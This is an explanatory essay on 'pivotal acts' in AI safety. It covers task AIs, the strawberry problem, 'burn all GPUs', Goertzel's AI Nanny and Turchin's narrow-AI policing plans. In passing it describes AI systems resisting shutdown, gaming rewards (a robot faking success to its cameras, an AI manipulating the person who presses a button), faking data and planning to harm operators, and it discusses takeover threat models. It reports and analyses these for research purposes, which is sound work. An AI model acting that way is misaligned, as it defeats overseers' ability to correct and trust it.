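# Preventing catastrophic AI without a fully aligned AI: enforcement systems and human uploads

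## What is a pivotal act, and why might it not need a fully aligned AI?

In writing about the risks of advanced AI, a pivotal act is an action that greatly improves the very long-run future by decisively raising the chance that humanity survives the arrival of machines more capable than people. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of reference articles. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the idea is still most closely associated with people around MIRI. It reached more readers after MIRI published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021.

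AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend for it. Yudkowsky and others think that nobody yet knows how to solve it completely, and that somebody may build a dangerously capable system before anyone learns how. They have therefore asked whether a more limited AI could perform a pivotal act, a decisive action that removes the immediate danger and lets people work on the full problem without a deadline. Such an AI might stop others from building dangerous AI, or it might turn human minds into software that can work on the problem at high speed.

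### Why full value alignment looks hard

Full value alignment means building an AI whose goals match what people value so well that they could safely give it unlimited power. Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives a standard argument that this is hard. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, friendship and freedom. These do not seem to reduce to one another. A little more freedom tends to make people a little happier, so a weak AI that aimed only at happiness might also promote freedom. A very powerful one could produce happiness more directly, for example by keeping a vast number of brains in a state of maximum happiness.

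Suppose a programmer tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. The programmer rules this out with labelled examples, and the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. After more explanation, it proposes a human in a convincing simulation. The programmer then has to explain that friends should be real, and then what a good friendship is. Each explanation adds something that the earlier ones did not imply.

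This would matter less if a short formula generated all of these preferences, as Jeremy Bentham hoped pleasure would, or if a nearly correct specification produced a nearly ideal future. One argument against such a formula is that hardly any 1,000-byte strings can be described in 990 bytes, because there are 2^80 times as many 1,000-byte strings as 990-byte ones. As a counterexample to the second possibility, Arbital describes an AI that has 950 of the specification's 1,000 bytes but achieves none of the available value, rather than 95% of it, because the missing bytes required that somebody be conscious to experience the good life that the rest described.

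Neither point is a proof. The counting argument concerns strings picked at random, and human values did not arise that way. The claim about the missing bytes rests on thought experiments, and *But exactly how complex and fragile?* expresses confusion about how far the traditional argument holds. The thesis also covers only goals that programmers write out directly, so it doesn't rule out an indirect goal, in which the AI itself works out what people value.

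Yudkowsky's proposal of this indirect kind is coherent extrapolated volition. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would do what existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider every argument and understood themselves perfectly, wherever most of them would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* advises against trying this with a first AI, because the task is open-ended and no operator would be in charge. Even defining a phrase like "know more" requires value judgements, so the builders would probably need an AI that had already learned to do what people mean before they could explain the goal to it.

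A note that Yudkowsky added to the article in 2023 shows how a reasonable-looking detail can fail. The article had suggested using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of a parliament to settle disagreements by bargaining. Thomas Cederborg observed that in Bostrom's original version, the bargaining starts from a lottery in which each participant has some chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, the lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly less than nothing. The 1% can therefore demand the whole future in return for doing no harm.

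If artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, is at most twenty years away, Arbital recommends planning first for a limited AI that performs some relatively simple pivotal act. Coherent extrapolated volition would be a goal for the second AI.

### The billion-year test

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Nobody can measure this, so in practice the test is whether the act changes what mainly determines how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. "Pivotal" originally covered disasters as well, such as an AI taking over the universe. Researchers kept finding that they had no clear way to talk specifically about acts that secure a good outcome, so by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for good events and "existential catastrophe" for bad ones.

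Yudkowsky presented "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one that readers should not stretch, because he expected them to try. One of his examples of something that doesn't qualify is an AI confined so tightly that it can only prove theorems its builders chose in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so the builders learn only that the theorem has a proof. Such a device could advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research. But mathematics has many other inputs, and the device would leave the danger from AI about the same.

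Money creates a similar temptation. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant wants to write about driverless cars and unemployed truckers because they know how to finish that paper. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each link may hold to some degree. The guard is meant to exclude arguments like this, in which someone treats a non-zero effect on the long-run future as a large one.

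The article also compares AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. Most cards are ordinary AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. A few are aces, which stand for superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. The dealer keeps going until an ace comes up or some other card stops the deal. However many ordinary cards are drawn, the aces are still in the deck.

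A joker that permanently prevented any ace from coming up would settle the game, but the outcome might not be good, because it would also rule out the red aces. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal even though the deal continued. A card that slowed the deal by 1% would not be pivotal, and neither would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, though Arbital calls the latter highly desirable.

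The threshold for a pivotal improvement lies somewhere between one percentage point and eighty, but the article does not specify where. Critics have objected to this gap. In 2022 the LessWrong writer Raemon complained in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people were using the term without having read the definition. One commenter replied that people should drop the term because it introduces an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and nudges them towards heroic plans. The commenter argued that engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by intervening in many places and adding layers of defence, not with one strong intervention. In terms of the cards, forty draws that each add one point would raise the odds from 50% to 90% without any single draw being pivotal.

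A defender of the concept answered that AGI destroys the world by default, so somebody has to act deliberately, and that a general rule about complex systems doesn't tell you when you are facing an exception. Raemon took a middle position, arguing that people who dislike the concept should stop using the word instead of watering it down, and that they still need to explain how their smaller measures add up to safety. That seems right. The objection is a reason not to look for a single heroic act, but a plan made of many small steps also has to end in safety, and a list of helpful measures does not show that it will. Another reader questioned the article's authority, suspecting that the "AI alignment researchers" whose usage it reports were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. That suspicion matters more to who gets to define the word than to whether the distinction is useful.

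### An AI that does one thing

Arbital lists a few candidate pivotal acts. One is enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive now. A limited AI would carry out the others. It could upload people and run them at speeds closer to an AI's own. It could prevent hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Or it could develop nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at molecular scale, if that gave the AI's operators a direct path to one of the other acts.

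Curing cancer and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, are not on the article's list of pivotal acts. A unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies is only a borderline case. The article doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that monitoring does little to resolve the danger unless the government can reliably stop what it detects.

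For any limited AI, the article treats the central question as which pivotal act would make an AI much safer to build if it does that act but not certain other things. It is easy to make something perfectly safe that cannot perform a pivotal act, such as Google Maps or a rock with a sum painted on it. But most acts worth doing seem to need general intelligence.

The system in question is a task AI, which is built to carry out a limited task set by its operators rather than to pursue human values in general. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts it with what Bostrom calls a sovereign, which acts on its own to pursue long-term goals. A task AI can finish its work within a limited region of space and time, with limited effort, and gains nothing by doing more. Its operators can answer questions before and during the work, and they have less to specify. Describing how to cure cancer without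 killing the patients is still difficult, but it may be simpler than describing everything that people value.

A bounded task may also need only bounded abilities. But greater power helps with almost any goal, so builders would have to block, in many places at once, an AI's tendency to acquire it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Limited AGI* (2017). Arbital therefore suggests only that the approach might bring the problem down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". People also keep giving a task AI orders for as long as they use it, and can keep being tempted to give selfish ones, a problem that a sovereign mostly avoids.

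Arbital's *Minimality principle* holds that the first powerful AI should do the least dangerous task that is still enough to prevent catastrophe. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking that a plan demands of the AI, so a plan with alarming physical steps may count as less dangerous than one that looks tame. On this view, an AI that searches for strategies in every field at once is more dangerous than one that searches within a single field. A careful design would therefore confine routine work to one field, require the operators' permission for any wider search, and have them check the results before the AI proceeds.

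### The acute risk period and the trouble with delay

The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably stops them. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines the period more broadly, to include nuclear war and every other means of destroying civilisation. Under that definition, it ends only once humanity has matured and spread across the stars. The narrower definition is the relevant one for pivotal acts involving AI.

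MIRI (2017), a fundraising and strategy update, described how a task AI might end the acute risk period. A project with a large enough lead to spend time on safety would build a "minimal" aligned AGI, with only the abilities needed for the job. The project would use it to automate a small set of scientific and engineering tasks to produce a technology that ends the acute risk. In the stable period that followed, people could improve their judgement, solve the full alignment problem and decide what kind of long-run future they want. MIRI wanted stability first because people who make irreversible decisions under severe time pressure will probably get them catastrophically wrong. Rob Bensinger of MIRI added that "minimal" referred to the system's abilities, and that developers still had to make safety their top priority. In 2017 MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all of its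 conditions.

The plan depends on the stable period lasting long enough. Raemon saw the term "pivotal act" stretched most on this point, by people who applied it to anything that delayed AGI for a few years or decades. Destroying every advanced chip factory in the world would be an enormous event, but their owners could rebuild them, and the world would then face much the same danger.

A commenter on Raemon's post explained that a six-year delay is enough if there is a second plan that will succeed provided humanity survives for six years after AGI becomes possible. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as the work takes. The commenter preferred acts that allow an open-ended delay, reasoning that people often fail to do something very new within a fixed number of years. Another commenter would settle for a ten-year delay to work on alignment, compared with the six-month lead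 he thought OpenAI had over the rest of the world. Whether ten years would be enough depends on how hard alignment is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

On some accounts, even a complete technical solution to alignment would not be enough, because someone would still have to prevent attacks. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a world in which many groups hold AGIs that obey them and whoever attacks first probably wins. The argument depends on attack being much easier than defence, which is open to dispute.

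### Two routes

The more direct route is to stop others with an enforcement system, human or automated, that detects and stops the development of dangerous AI. An early version is Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny, an AI that would watch over the world and delay superintelligence. States could also stop dangerous development by agreement, and MIRI itself has moved towards this approach. In 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, leading to a coordinated halt on frontier development. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch likewise prefers a pivotal process, in which many institutions together achieve what a pivotal act would.

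Uploading changes who works on alignment and leaves the outside world as it is. An upload is a person who exists as a whole brain emulation, which is software that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In Arbital's example, a task AI uploads fifty researchers and runs them at far above human speed. They might still fail to solve alignment, so the article compares this act to a card that adds red aces rather than one that ends the game.

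The two routes could be combined. An enforcement system holds off the danger but does not solve alignment, and uploads could use that time to work on alignment. The faster they worked, the less time the enforcement system would have to last. Uploads could also come first and design a better enforcement system than anyone can design today, but something else would have to keep the world safe until they finished.

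## Is an AI that does one decisive task easier to align than one that shares our values?

A task AI's work ends, and its operators have to explain less to it than if it had to share their values. Suppose a project asks a task AI to build a machine that scans human brains. The job is small compared with the world, so the project can also ask the AI to leave nearly everything else unchanged. The operators decide what the scanner is for, so they can read the plan and halt the work.

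The builders can also try to limit what the AI thinks about. Yudkowsky described the aim as avoiding a dangerous search altogether, rather than running it and trying to make sure the answer is safe. In a written debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of alignment in September 2021, Yudkowsky guessed that the first usable solution would be 98% keeping the AI's attention off dangerous subjects it doesn't need. The other 2% would be letting it think about one dangerous subject without coming up with a plan that kills everyone.

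Some designs build in such a restriction from the start. Arbital uses the term "behaviorist genie" for an AI that may know a great deal about matter but must not model human minds in detail. It could still build the brain scanner if it could do so without simulating whole brains as test cases. An oracle would only answer questions, perhaps from a restricted set.

The people who think even this is hard would accept an imperfectly aligned AI. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AI that completed a pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks present methods fail to meet even that standard.

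### What the builders would still have to solve

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the deliberately silly example of painting every car on Earth pink. A safe task AI paints the cars and stops. It doesn't paint everything that might conceivably be a car, fill the galaxies with tiny pink cars, or leave behind nanomachines that keep copying themselves after the last car is painted. It also doesn't run over people in the way or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper.

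The builders have to teach the AI its task, and examples alone may not be enough. Suppose one operator shows a camera strawberries and other objects, and a second operator presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The examples fit both "strawberry" and "whatever makes that person press the button". An AI that learned to pursue button presses could succeed by studying the person and finding some other way to get the button pressed. In a comment on the article, a researcher reported a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team showed a robot how to put a block into a slot and trained it to recognise success. The robot then held the block where it appeared to the cameras to be in the slot, although it was far away. The team apparently solved this by giving the robot data about the position of its own joints, but they could do so only because they had noticed the problem.

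One partial remedy is to have the AI learn narrow concepts. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, then "odd numbers" fits, but "primes between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer unexpected numbers. After seeing twenty good burritos, an AI that learned this way would make a twenty-first much like them, without anyone having to show it a poisonous burrito labelled as wrong. Another remedy is to have the AI notice when several simple concepts fit. If all the photographs of hidden tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photographs of empty forest on cloudy ones, the AI should ask its users whether they mean tanks or sunshine.

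Side effects are a separate problem. Arbital gives the example of an AI that fills a cauldron using a self-replicating robot, which then floods inhabited areas. The hope is that "large effect" is a simpler idea than "bad effect", so that an AI could avoid floods without knowing what is wrong with them. But an AI could also keep its effects small by freezing everything within reach or, if its task was to paint cars pink, by altering people's brains so that nobody notices the change. The harder it tries to have no effect, the more of these loopholes it will find. The builders therefore also want an AI that doesn't try too hard at anything. Asking it to settle for a good enough result is not sufficient, because it might still get a car painted by building a second AI that optimises without limit.

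The AI also has to accept correction. If the operators press the abort button while it is building nanomachines, the nanomachines must switch off too. MIRI tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. The general obstacle is that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to stay on, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to ignore this reason with teaching a system that understands arithmetic that 222 + 222 is 555. The training might work on the practice problems but fail on new ones.

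The behaviorist genie is appealing because an AI that knows little about people would find it harder to manipulate them. But that ignorance would also limit which instructions it could follow. In one writer's imagined order for a pivotal task, the operator asks for the power to shut down unsafe AI projects with little disruption, and adds that the AI should interpret the whole order as intended. An AI with no model of its operator could not follow that last instruction.

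Perhaps the most important uncertainty is how much of the total difficulty the two kinds of AI share. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this in the comments on Arbital's article about task AIs. Christiano imagined a task AI that usually predicts what its operator would say and only occasionally asks, since waiting for a real person at every decision would be far too slow. He expected its mistakes to be mostly harmless, because an AI able to do useful work would be unlikely to predict that the operator would order their own death. Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes from a powerful search for proposals that people would approve, because it would find some that people would approve by mistake and that would kill them.

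Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI pursuing human values would be much harder to build than a cautious task AI. But he also thought it possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything at all that its builders specify, and to keep doing it as it changes itself. In that case, an AI that shares our values would be only about 1% harder to build than a task AI.

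### The strawberry problem

Yudkowsky's best-known example of a task for a limited AI is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and then do nothing else. Nobody can do this now, so the AI would have to invent the technology, and success would show that it was very capable. Making a strawberry instead of something it preferred would show that the builders could direct it, and stopping afterwards would show that it accepted limits. The task involves almost no human values, so it separates the problem of controlling a powerful AI from that of deciding what a good future is.

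Some readers found the example needlessly odd and preferred a test in which a robot walks into a stranger's house and makes coffee. A defender answered that a robot could do this with far less intelligence, and that a person watching through a camera could control it remotely. The builders would therefore learn little from it about an AI that can do things they can't. Others complained that "nothing else" has no clear meaning, since the atoms have to come from somewhere and the computers use power. The defender suggested filling a room, or even a football stadium if necessary, with supplies, and counting the test as passed if the AI does not steer the world outside.

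A more serious objection is that an AI that shared our values would fail the strawberry test, because passing would require it to make strawberries without intervening while about 1.8 people die every second. The critic who raised this concluded that the strawberry problem might be harder than the alignment people need to survive. The objection slightly misses the purpose of the test, which is meant for a different kind of AI, but it does show that an AI could be safe without passing.

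The same critic doubted that training would naturally produce a mind that does one thing and stops. The habits of thought that led an AI to create one puppy would probably lead it to create another. Many people care about dogs, so at least one process produces minds that do, but no known process produces a mind whose only lasting concern is a single strawberry. This argument relies on human examples and a guess about how AIs learn, but it challenges a central assumption in the case for a task AI, that a goal with an end is easier to instil than one without.

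Other writers have suggested that full value alignment might be easier to specify than one decisive task. One argued that "what a given agent wants" is a natural concept, which might make it easier to define than a strawberry on a plate. Another thought that formally defining a GPU, an AI laboratory and the shutdown of a laboratory might be more complicated than indirectly defining a good goal. These arguments matter most if the builders have to write the goal as mathematics. Builders who train an AI on examples don't need a formal definition of a laboratory, but they face the button problem.

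### Is any safe act strong enough?

An AI that is easier to align helps only if it can do something decisive. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argued that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", meaning one weak enough for an AI to perform safely but powerful enough to stop other people's AI from destroying the world. He sees no reason why one should exist.

The argument starts from Yudkowsky's expectation that five more projects will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. A weak, safe AI would not stop them. Stopping them requires something people cannot do now, since otherwise they could do it without an AI. An AI that works out how must see things that people cannot, so it would not be weak enough to be harmless, and it would be dangerous unless its builders had succeeded in making it safe.

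Human checking doesn't solve this, in his view, because an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance is weaker than people in that field. Practice doesn't solve it either. A chess program can lose a million games while it learns, but an AI can't fail a thousand times to disarm the world's AI projects without somebody noticing, so whatever makes it safe has to carry over from harmless training to the first real attempt.

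Yudkowsky's example of an act that would be strong enough is "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units, the chips used to train most large AI models). The AI would build self-replicating nanomachines to find and destroy GPUs everywhere. He does not propose doing this, because the nanomachines would have to operate in the open world, where the AI's builders would need to get too many details right. He uses the example as a slight overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, and tests alignment ideas by asking whether a proposed method could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. In his 2021 debate with Ngo, he said he had another act in mind, which he did not name, that would be easier to align but was also politically unacceptable.

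This makes the argument hard to assess. If the easiest pivotal act is easier than burning all GPUs, readers need to know how much easier, and the example doesn't show that. The claim that no weak act exists also rests partly on people having looked for one without finding it. That is some evidence, but few people looked.

The fact that people can't do something now doesn't necessarily mean that only a dangerous intelligence could. It may take too many workers or too much money, or governments may not want to do it. An AI no cleverer than a good engineer could change what is possible if it were cheap and a million copies could work at once. Ngo suggested two acts that depend less on exceptional intelligence. An AI might monitor every serious AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together without each suspecting the other of racing in secret. Or it might help produce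 demonstrations of the danger that frighten the main decision-makers into slowing down.

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to say that neither was pivotal enough. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky dismisses a similar idea, using GPT-4 to improve public debate, because it would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory six months later. That objection seems right about public debate in general but less obviously right about monitoring, because a monitoring system that governments enforced could stop a laboratory. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had raised a related objection to the AI Nanny, and any plan to stop others by force might frighten rivals before anyone could carry it out.

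### Does so much power require an AI that plans?

Yudkowsky's conclusion also depends on the claim that an AI can't be brilliant at engineering without being good at pursuing goals. Ngo thought it plausible that one could, in which case a strong AI might be safe. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete for power, and each person starts life knowing almost nothing, which favours a flexible mind. Developers train AI on other things. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could do some reasoning but lost track of it when it ran for long. An AI scientist might similarly work well for a few hours but forget what it was doing after a week if nobody had trained it to keep going.

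Yudkowsky answered that a system that learns to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its builders want that, because the two skills are nearly the same. He thought that solving hard problems and gaining power over the world overlap in the same way, since both involve searching for actions that bring about a chosen result. He also doubted that a short working memory would remain an effective safeguard. He recalled that one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, could later handle about 4,000.

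He made an exception for pure mathematics. A program might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a vast memory of simple patterns with a deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. If aliens offered a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of one difficult theorem, he would start work on such a program at once. Science is more dangerous because the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments, which is already a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data from experiments it had no part in would be safer, but he could think of no pivotal act that it could perform.

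### AI that only advises or designs

One way to limit a capable AI's contact with the world is to have it write plans and let people carry them out. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this, Yudkowsky objected that it makes little difference whether an AI sends a DNA sequence to a laboratory or a person retypes it into an email. Either way, the AI has searched for an output that leads to some result, and the people who read the output help bring that result about. Ngo then imagined a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky granted that this would be less dangerous, but pointed out that anyone could describe the real world to it as a hypothetical. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, noted that writing a plan still differs from executing it, and Yudkowsky agreed but said that one more line of code would remove the difference.

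Ngo also asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its effort on the problem and only 1% on influencing the people who would use the answer. Yudkowsky replied that if a system that designs nanomachines spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators, that would be lethal. This is fair if that 1% includes finished plans, but it is less clear that an AI rewarded only for better engineering would develop them.

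An AI that only designed things might avoid the problem by never learning about people. Yudkowsky compared it to a beaver, which builds dams without general intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is an encouraging precedent. A successor could perhaps design nanomachines just as safely, if that were the same sort of problem. Yudkowsky didn't think it was, though he ranked a narrow designer among the more plausible miracles to hope for. Ngo suggested comparing the reward such an AI would gain from modelling people with the reward from getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that evolution never rewarded people for building nuclear reactors, but the ability to do so came with the toolmaking and scheming it did reward. Ngo thought this happened because each generation of people, unlike an AI, has to relearn so much. Neither could settle the point,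 because evolution is the only example of a process that has produced general intelligence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the alignment problem as solved if people avoid a harmful AI takeover, build potentially dangerous superintelligent agents, and can get some of the main benefits of superintelligence from them. This standard requires more than completing one decisive task, but the AI need not share human values. Yudkowsky presents a choice between an AI that wants exactly what we want and one that accepts correction against its own interests. Carlsmith points out that people fit neither description. They want different things and would resist being killed or brainwashed, yet they don't usually try to take over the world. They lack the power, have moral inhibitions, and would rather do other things. An AI might be safe for similar reasons, which depend on its surroundings as well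 as its goals.

Carlsmith recognises that the comparison with people is weaker for an AI that could take over easily, so he suggests looking for ways to avoid building one. Large numbers of fast AIs, each only somewhat smarter than a person, might provide many of the same benefits with less risk.

He is also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about checking an AI's work. Anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them, however clever the machine that found them. With help from other AIs, people could probably tell whether a new solar cell or cancer treatment worked, although they would need some reason to believe that the AI had not faked the data or tampered with the instruments. This argument is stronger for some pivotal acts than for others, since a project could test a brain scanner on animals and examine the results for years but could not rehearse destroying every GPU.

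How capable the AI has to be also affects how much its odd motives matter. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that training gives an AI a messy set of alien drives, which lead to good behaviour in training but disaster in unfamiliar situations. According to *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, this worry is serious but weaker for AIs of intermediate ability, the ones that could help most with making later AI safe. If such an AI could perform a pivotal act, aligning it to that task would be much easier than full value alignment. If the act needs an AI closer to a GPU-burner, the task is still simpler to describe, but the builders have to control an AI nearly as dangerous as the one they were trying to avoid.

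## Could an AI that is not superintelligent police AI development?

Policing looks like a promising job for a limited AI because people of ordinary ability already do it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was trying to build AGI himself, made the best-known proposal for an AI that polices technology in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), but he called for a machine well above human level.

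Goertzel believed that nobody could halt technological progress, that it was letting smaller and less skilled groups do more and more damage, and that regulators were already too slow to keep up. If the United States gave up AI research, he expected China and Russia to take advantage rather than do the same. He also thought nobody had any idea how to build a superintelligence that would reliably treat people well, but a temporary guardian seemed to him much easier to build.

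### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Goertzel called the Nanny "mildly superhuman", but he also described it as roughly as far above people as people are above apes, which suggests a larger gap. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and would control a vast number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in buildings. It would have explicit goals and choose the actions it calculated would best serve them.

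Under these goals, the Nanny must strongly resist changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and it must avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It must also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary necessities, and prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals. It should stay open to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its instructions. Finally, it must hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

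The name reflects that handover, since a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then leaves. Goertzel wanted to give humanity time to prepare for the Singularity, the point at which machines far surpass human intelligence and transform the world. He chose 200 years more or less arbitrarily. If nobody had solved the hard problems by then, people could launch the Nanny again. If somebody solved them after 20 years, everyone would have to wait another 180, which he considered a minor drawback because the Nanny would keep them alive and comfortable. His 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considered a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

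People would keep little control over the Nanny, because nobody could dismiss it before the 180-year wait ended. A task AI's operators, by contrast, can halt it at any point. Goertzel imagined a critic asking what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and he answered only "Oops."

### Would a safe Nanny be any easier to build?

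Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, of the institute that later became MIRI, raised the standard objection in 2012. According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. If so, building a Nanny first would gain no time, because anyone who could build one safely could nearly build the final system instead.

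Goertzel's own list of goals supports much of this. To avoid actions that most people would oppose, the Nanny has to predict how billions of people would judge plans they have never heard of. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar problem. The instruction to abolish disease and scarcity has no natural stopping point. An off switch is a technology that threatens the Nanny's ability to pursue its goals, so a literal-minded Nanny would prevent anyone from building one.

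Goertzel admitted he had no perfect way to specify the Nanny's goals. He relied on its goal of staying open to correction, but recognised it might misinterpret that goal too. He was less worried that it would turn on people, because he saw no reason for a machine designed around fixed goals to change them. Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems will seek resources and power, but Goertzel thought this applied mainly to AIs competing with rough equals. However, power helps with nearly any goal, including the Nanny's, even when an AI has no rivals.

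A friendly superintelligence would have to keep its goals intact while repeatedly redesigning itself. The Nanny avoids this serious problem because it would hardly redesign itself. Goertzel found it wholly implausible that the Nanny could be the harder of the two to build. A reader of *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* agreed that the Nanny would probably take less understanding to build, but thought Anissimov was right to challenge Goertzel's certainty that he could design one that worked.

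How much easier it would be depends on the kind of AI. Goertzel had in mind systems such as his own OpenCog, in which programmers write the goals down explicitly. He conceded that turning an AGI into a Nanny could be harder if its designers only weakly understood how it represented the world, as with a close copy of the human brain. Developers of today's large neural networks have the same problem. They train the networks on examples and have no list of goals to edit. The objection is therefore stronger now than in 2012, at least against a Nanny as capable as Goertzel's.

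### Turchin's way around the objection

Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, accepted the objection and looked for a Nanny that would not be superintelligent. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, written around 2018, he used TRIZ, a method of invention that treats a difficult problem as a contradiction to resolve. The contradiction he set out to resolve was that AGI must exist and not exist at the same time.

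Ordinary engineering standards forbid building a self-improving AI because nobody can prove it safe or test it in gradual steps. They would also forbid a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction. But no authority can watch every laboratory, and Turchin thought the race between the United States and China made a voluntary halt unlikely. He also feared that without powerful AI, the world would fall to some other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, that only AI-powered control could prevent.

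Turchin described three kinds of partial AI. The first would lack agency and serve as an extension of a person's own mind, as Elon Musk hopes to achieve with his company Neuralink's brain implants. The second would be an uploaded human and therefore not artificial. Turchin left this option to a companion article. He chose the third, an AI without general intelligence, and proposed building the Nanny from narrow AI systems, which each do one kind of work well, such as recognising faces or playing Go. Large amounts of data would make up for their limited ability to reason.

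Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, placed this idea on a scale of possible Nannies. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. A more capable Nanny would be a large data-driven AI, built by an international project on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. A network of narrow AIs acting as police comes next. The most capable is Goertzel's Nanny, which they agreed would pose the same problems as any other superintelligence.

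They thought the international project could make its AI safer by building it from many opaque neural networks, which would make it hard for the AI to improve itself. This safeguard seems doubtful, since the same opacity would make the AI hard for people to inspect.

### How the police would get their authority

AI police could watch every laboratory in the world only if every government let them in. Turchin therefore proposed that a state first use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. The state would then set up worldwide surveillance and either ban advanced AI research or let it proceed slowly along a safe path.

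He expected the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower to gain the lead. Such an agency has money, secret data and skilled staff, and it can read everything outside researchers publish without publishing its own work. He estimated that the US National Security Agency had about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion. He thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination for a project of this size.

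Narrow AI might give such a state better military planning, cheaper weapons or much better knowledge of what its rivals were doing. Turchin hoped that the state could then make its rivals accept inspections without a war, although it might have to demonstrate its strength first to convince them.

Turchin presented the plan as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational actor, but he did not recommend it. He said there was nothing good about it and would have much preferred countries to form a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks. But even a committee formed peacefully would need AI police to monitor dangerous research. Turchin and colleagues later came to a similar conclusion, that a UN agency for AI would have to be able to use force to be effective. This would make it in practice a world government whose only job would be containing AI. They thought countries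 would agree to such an agency only after some spectacular AI accident.

### A lead that is short and hard to recognise

Turchin thought that an advantage from narrow AI might last no more than a year. Competition in AI research is fierce, and the leader cannot rely on a self-improving machine to extend its lead.

The leader might also fail to realise that it was ahead. The United States had nuclear superiority in the 1940s, but it could not be sure how far the Soviet Union had got, because in 1947 the Soviets hinted that the bomb was no longer a secret. Turchin concluded that a state would need to learn its opponents' real capabilities before trying to use its own, which is why an advantage in intelligence-gathering appealed to him. When the Allies broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, they could infer that they were ahead, because an enemy with similar codebreaking machines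 would have switched to harder codes.

Enigma is an encouraging example, but it shows only that one side had a lead in one field, and the Allies still had to win the war. A state that could read all its rivals' messages might know it was ahead and still be unable to make them open their laboratories.

According to Turchin, the AI risk writer Kaj Sotala distinguished a decisive advantage from a weaker "major strategic advantage", which an AI could provide without being superintelligent. Turchin acknowledged that most of what he himself described belonged in the weaker category, and that a smaller advantage would make the attempt riskier, less certain and possibly more violent.

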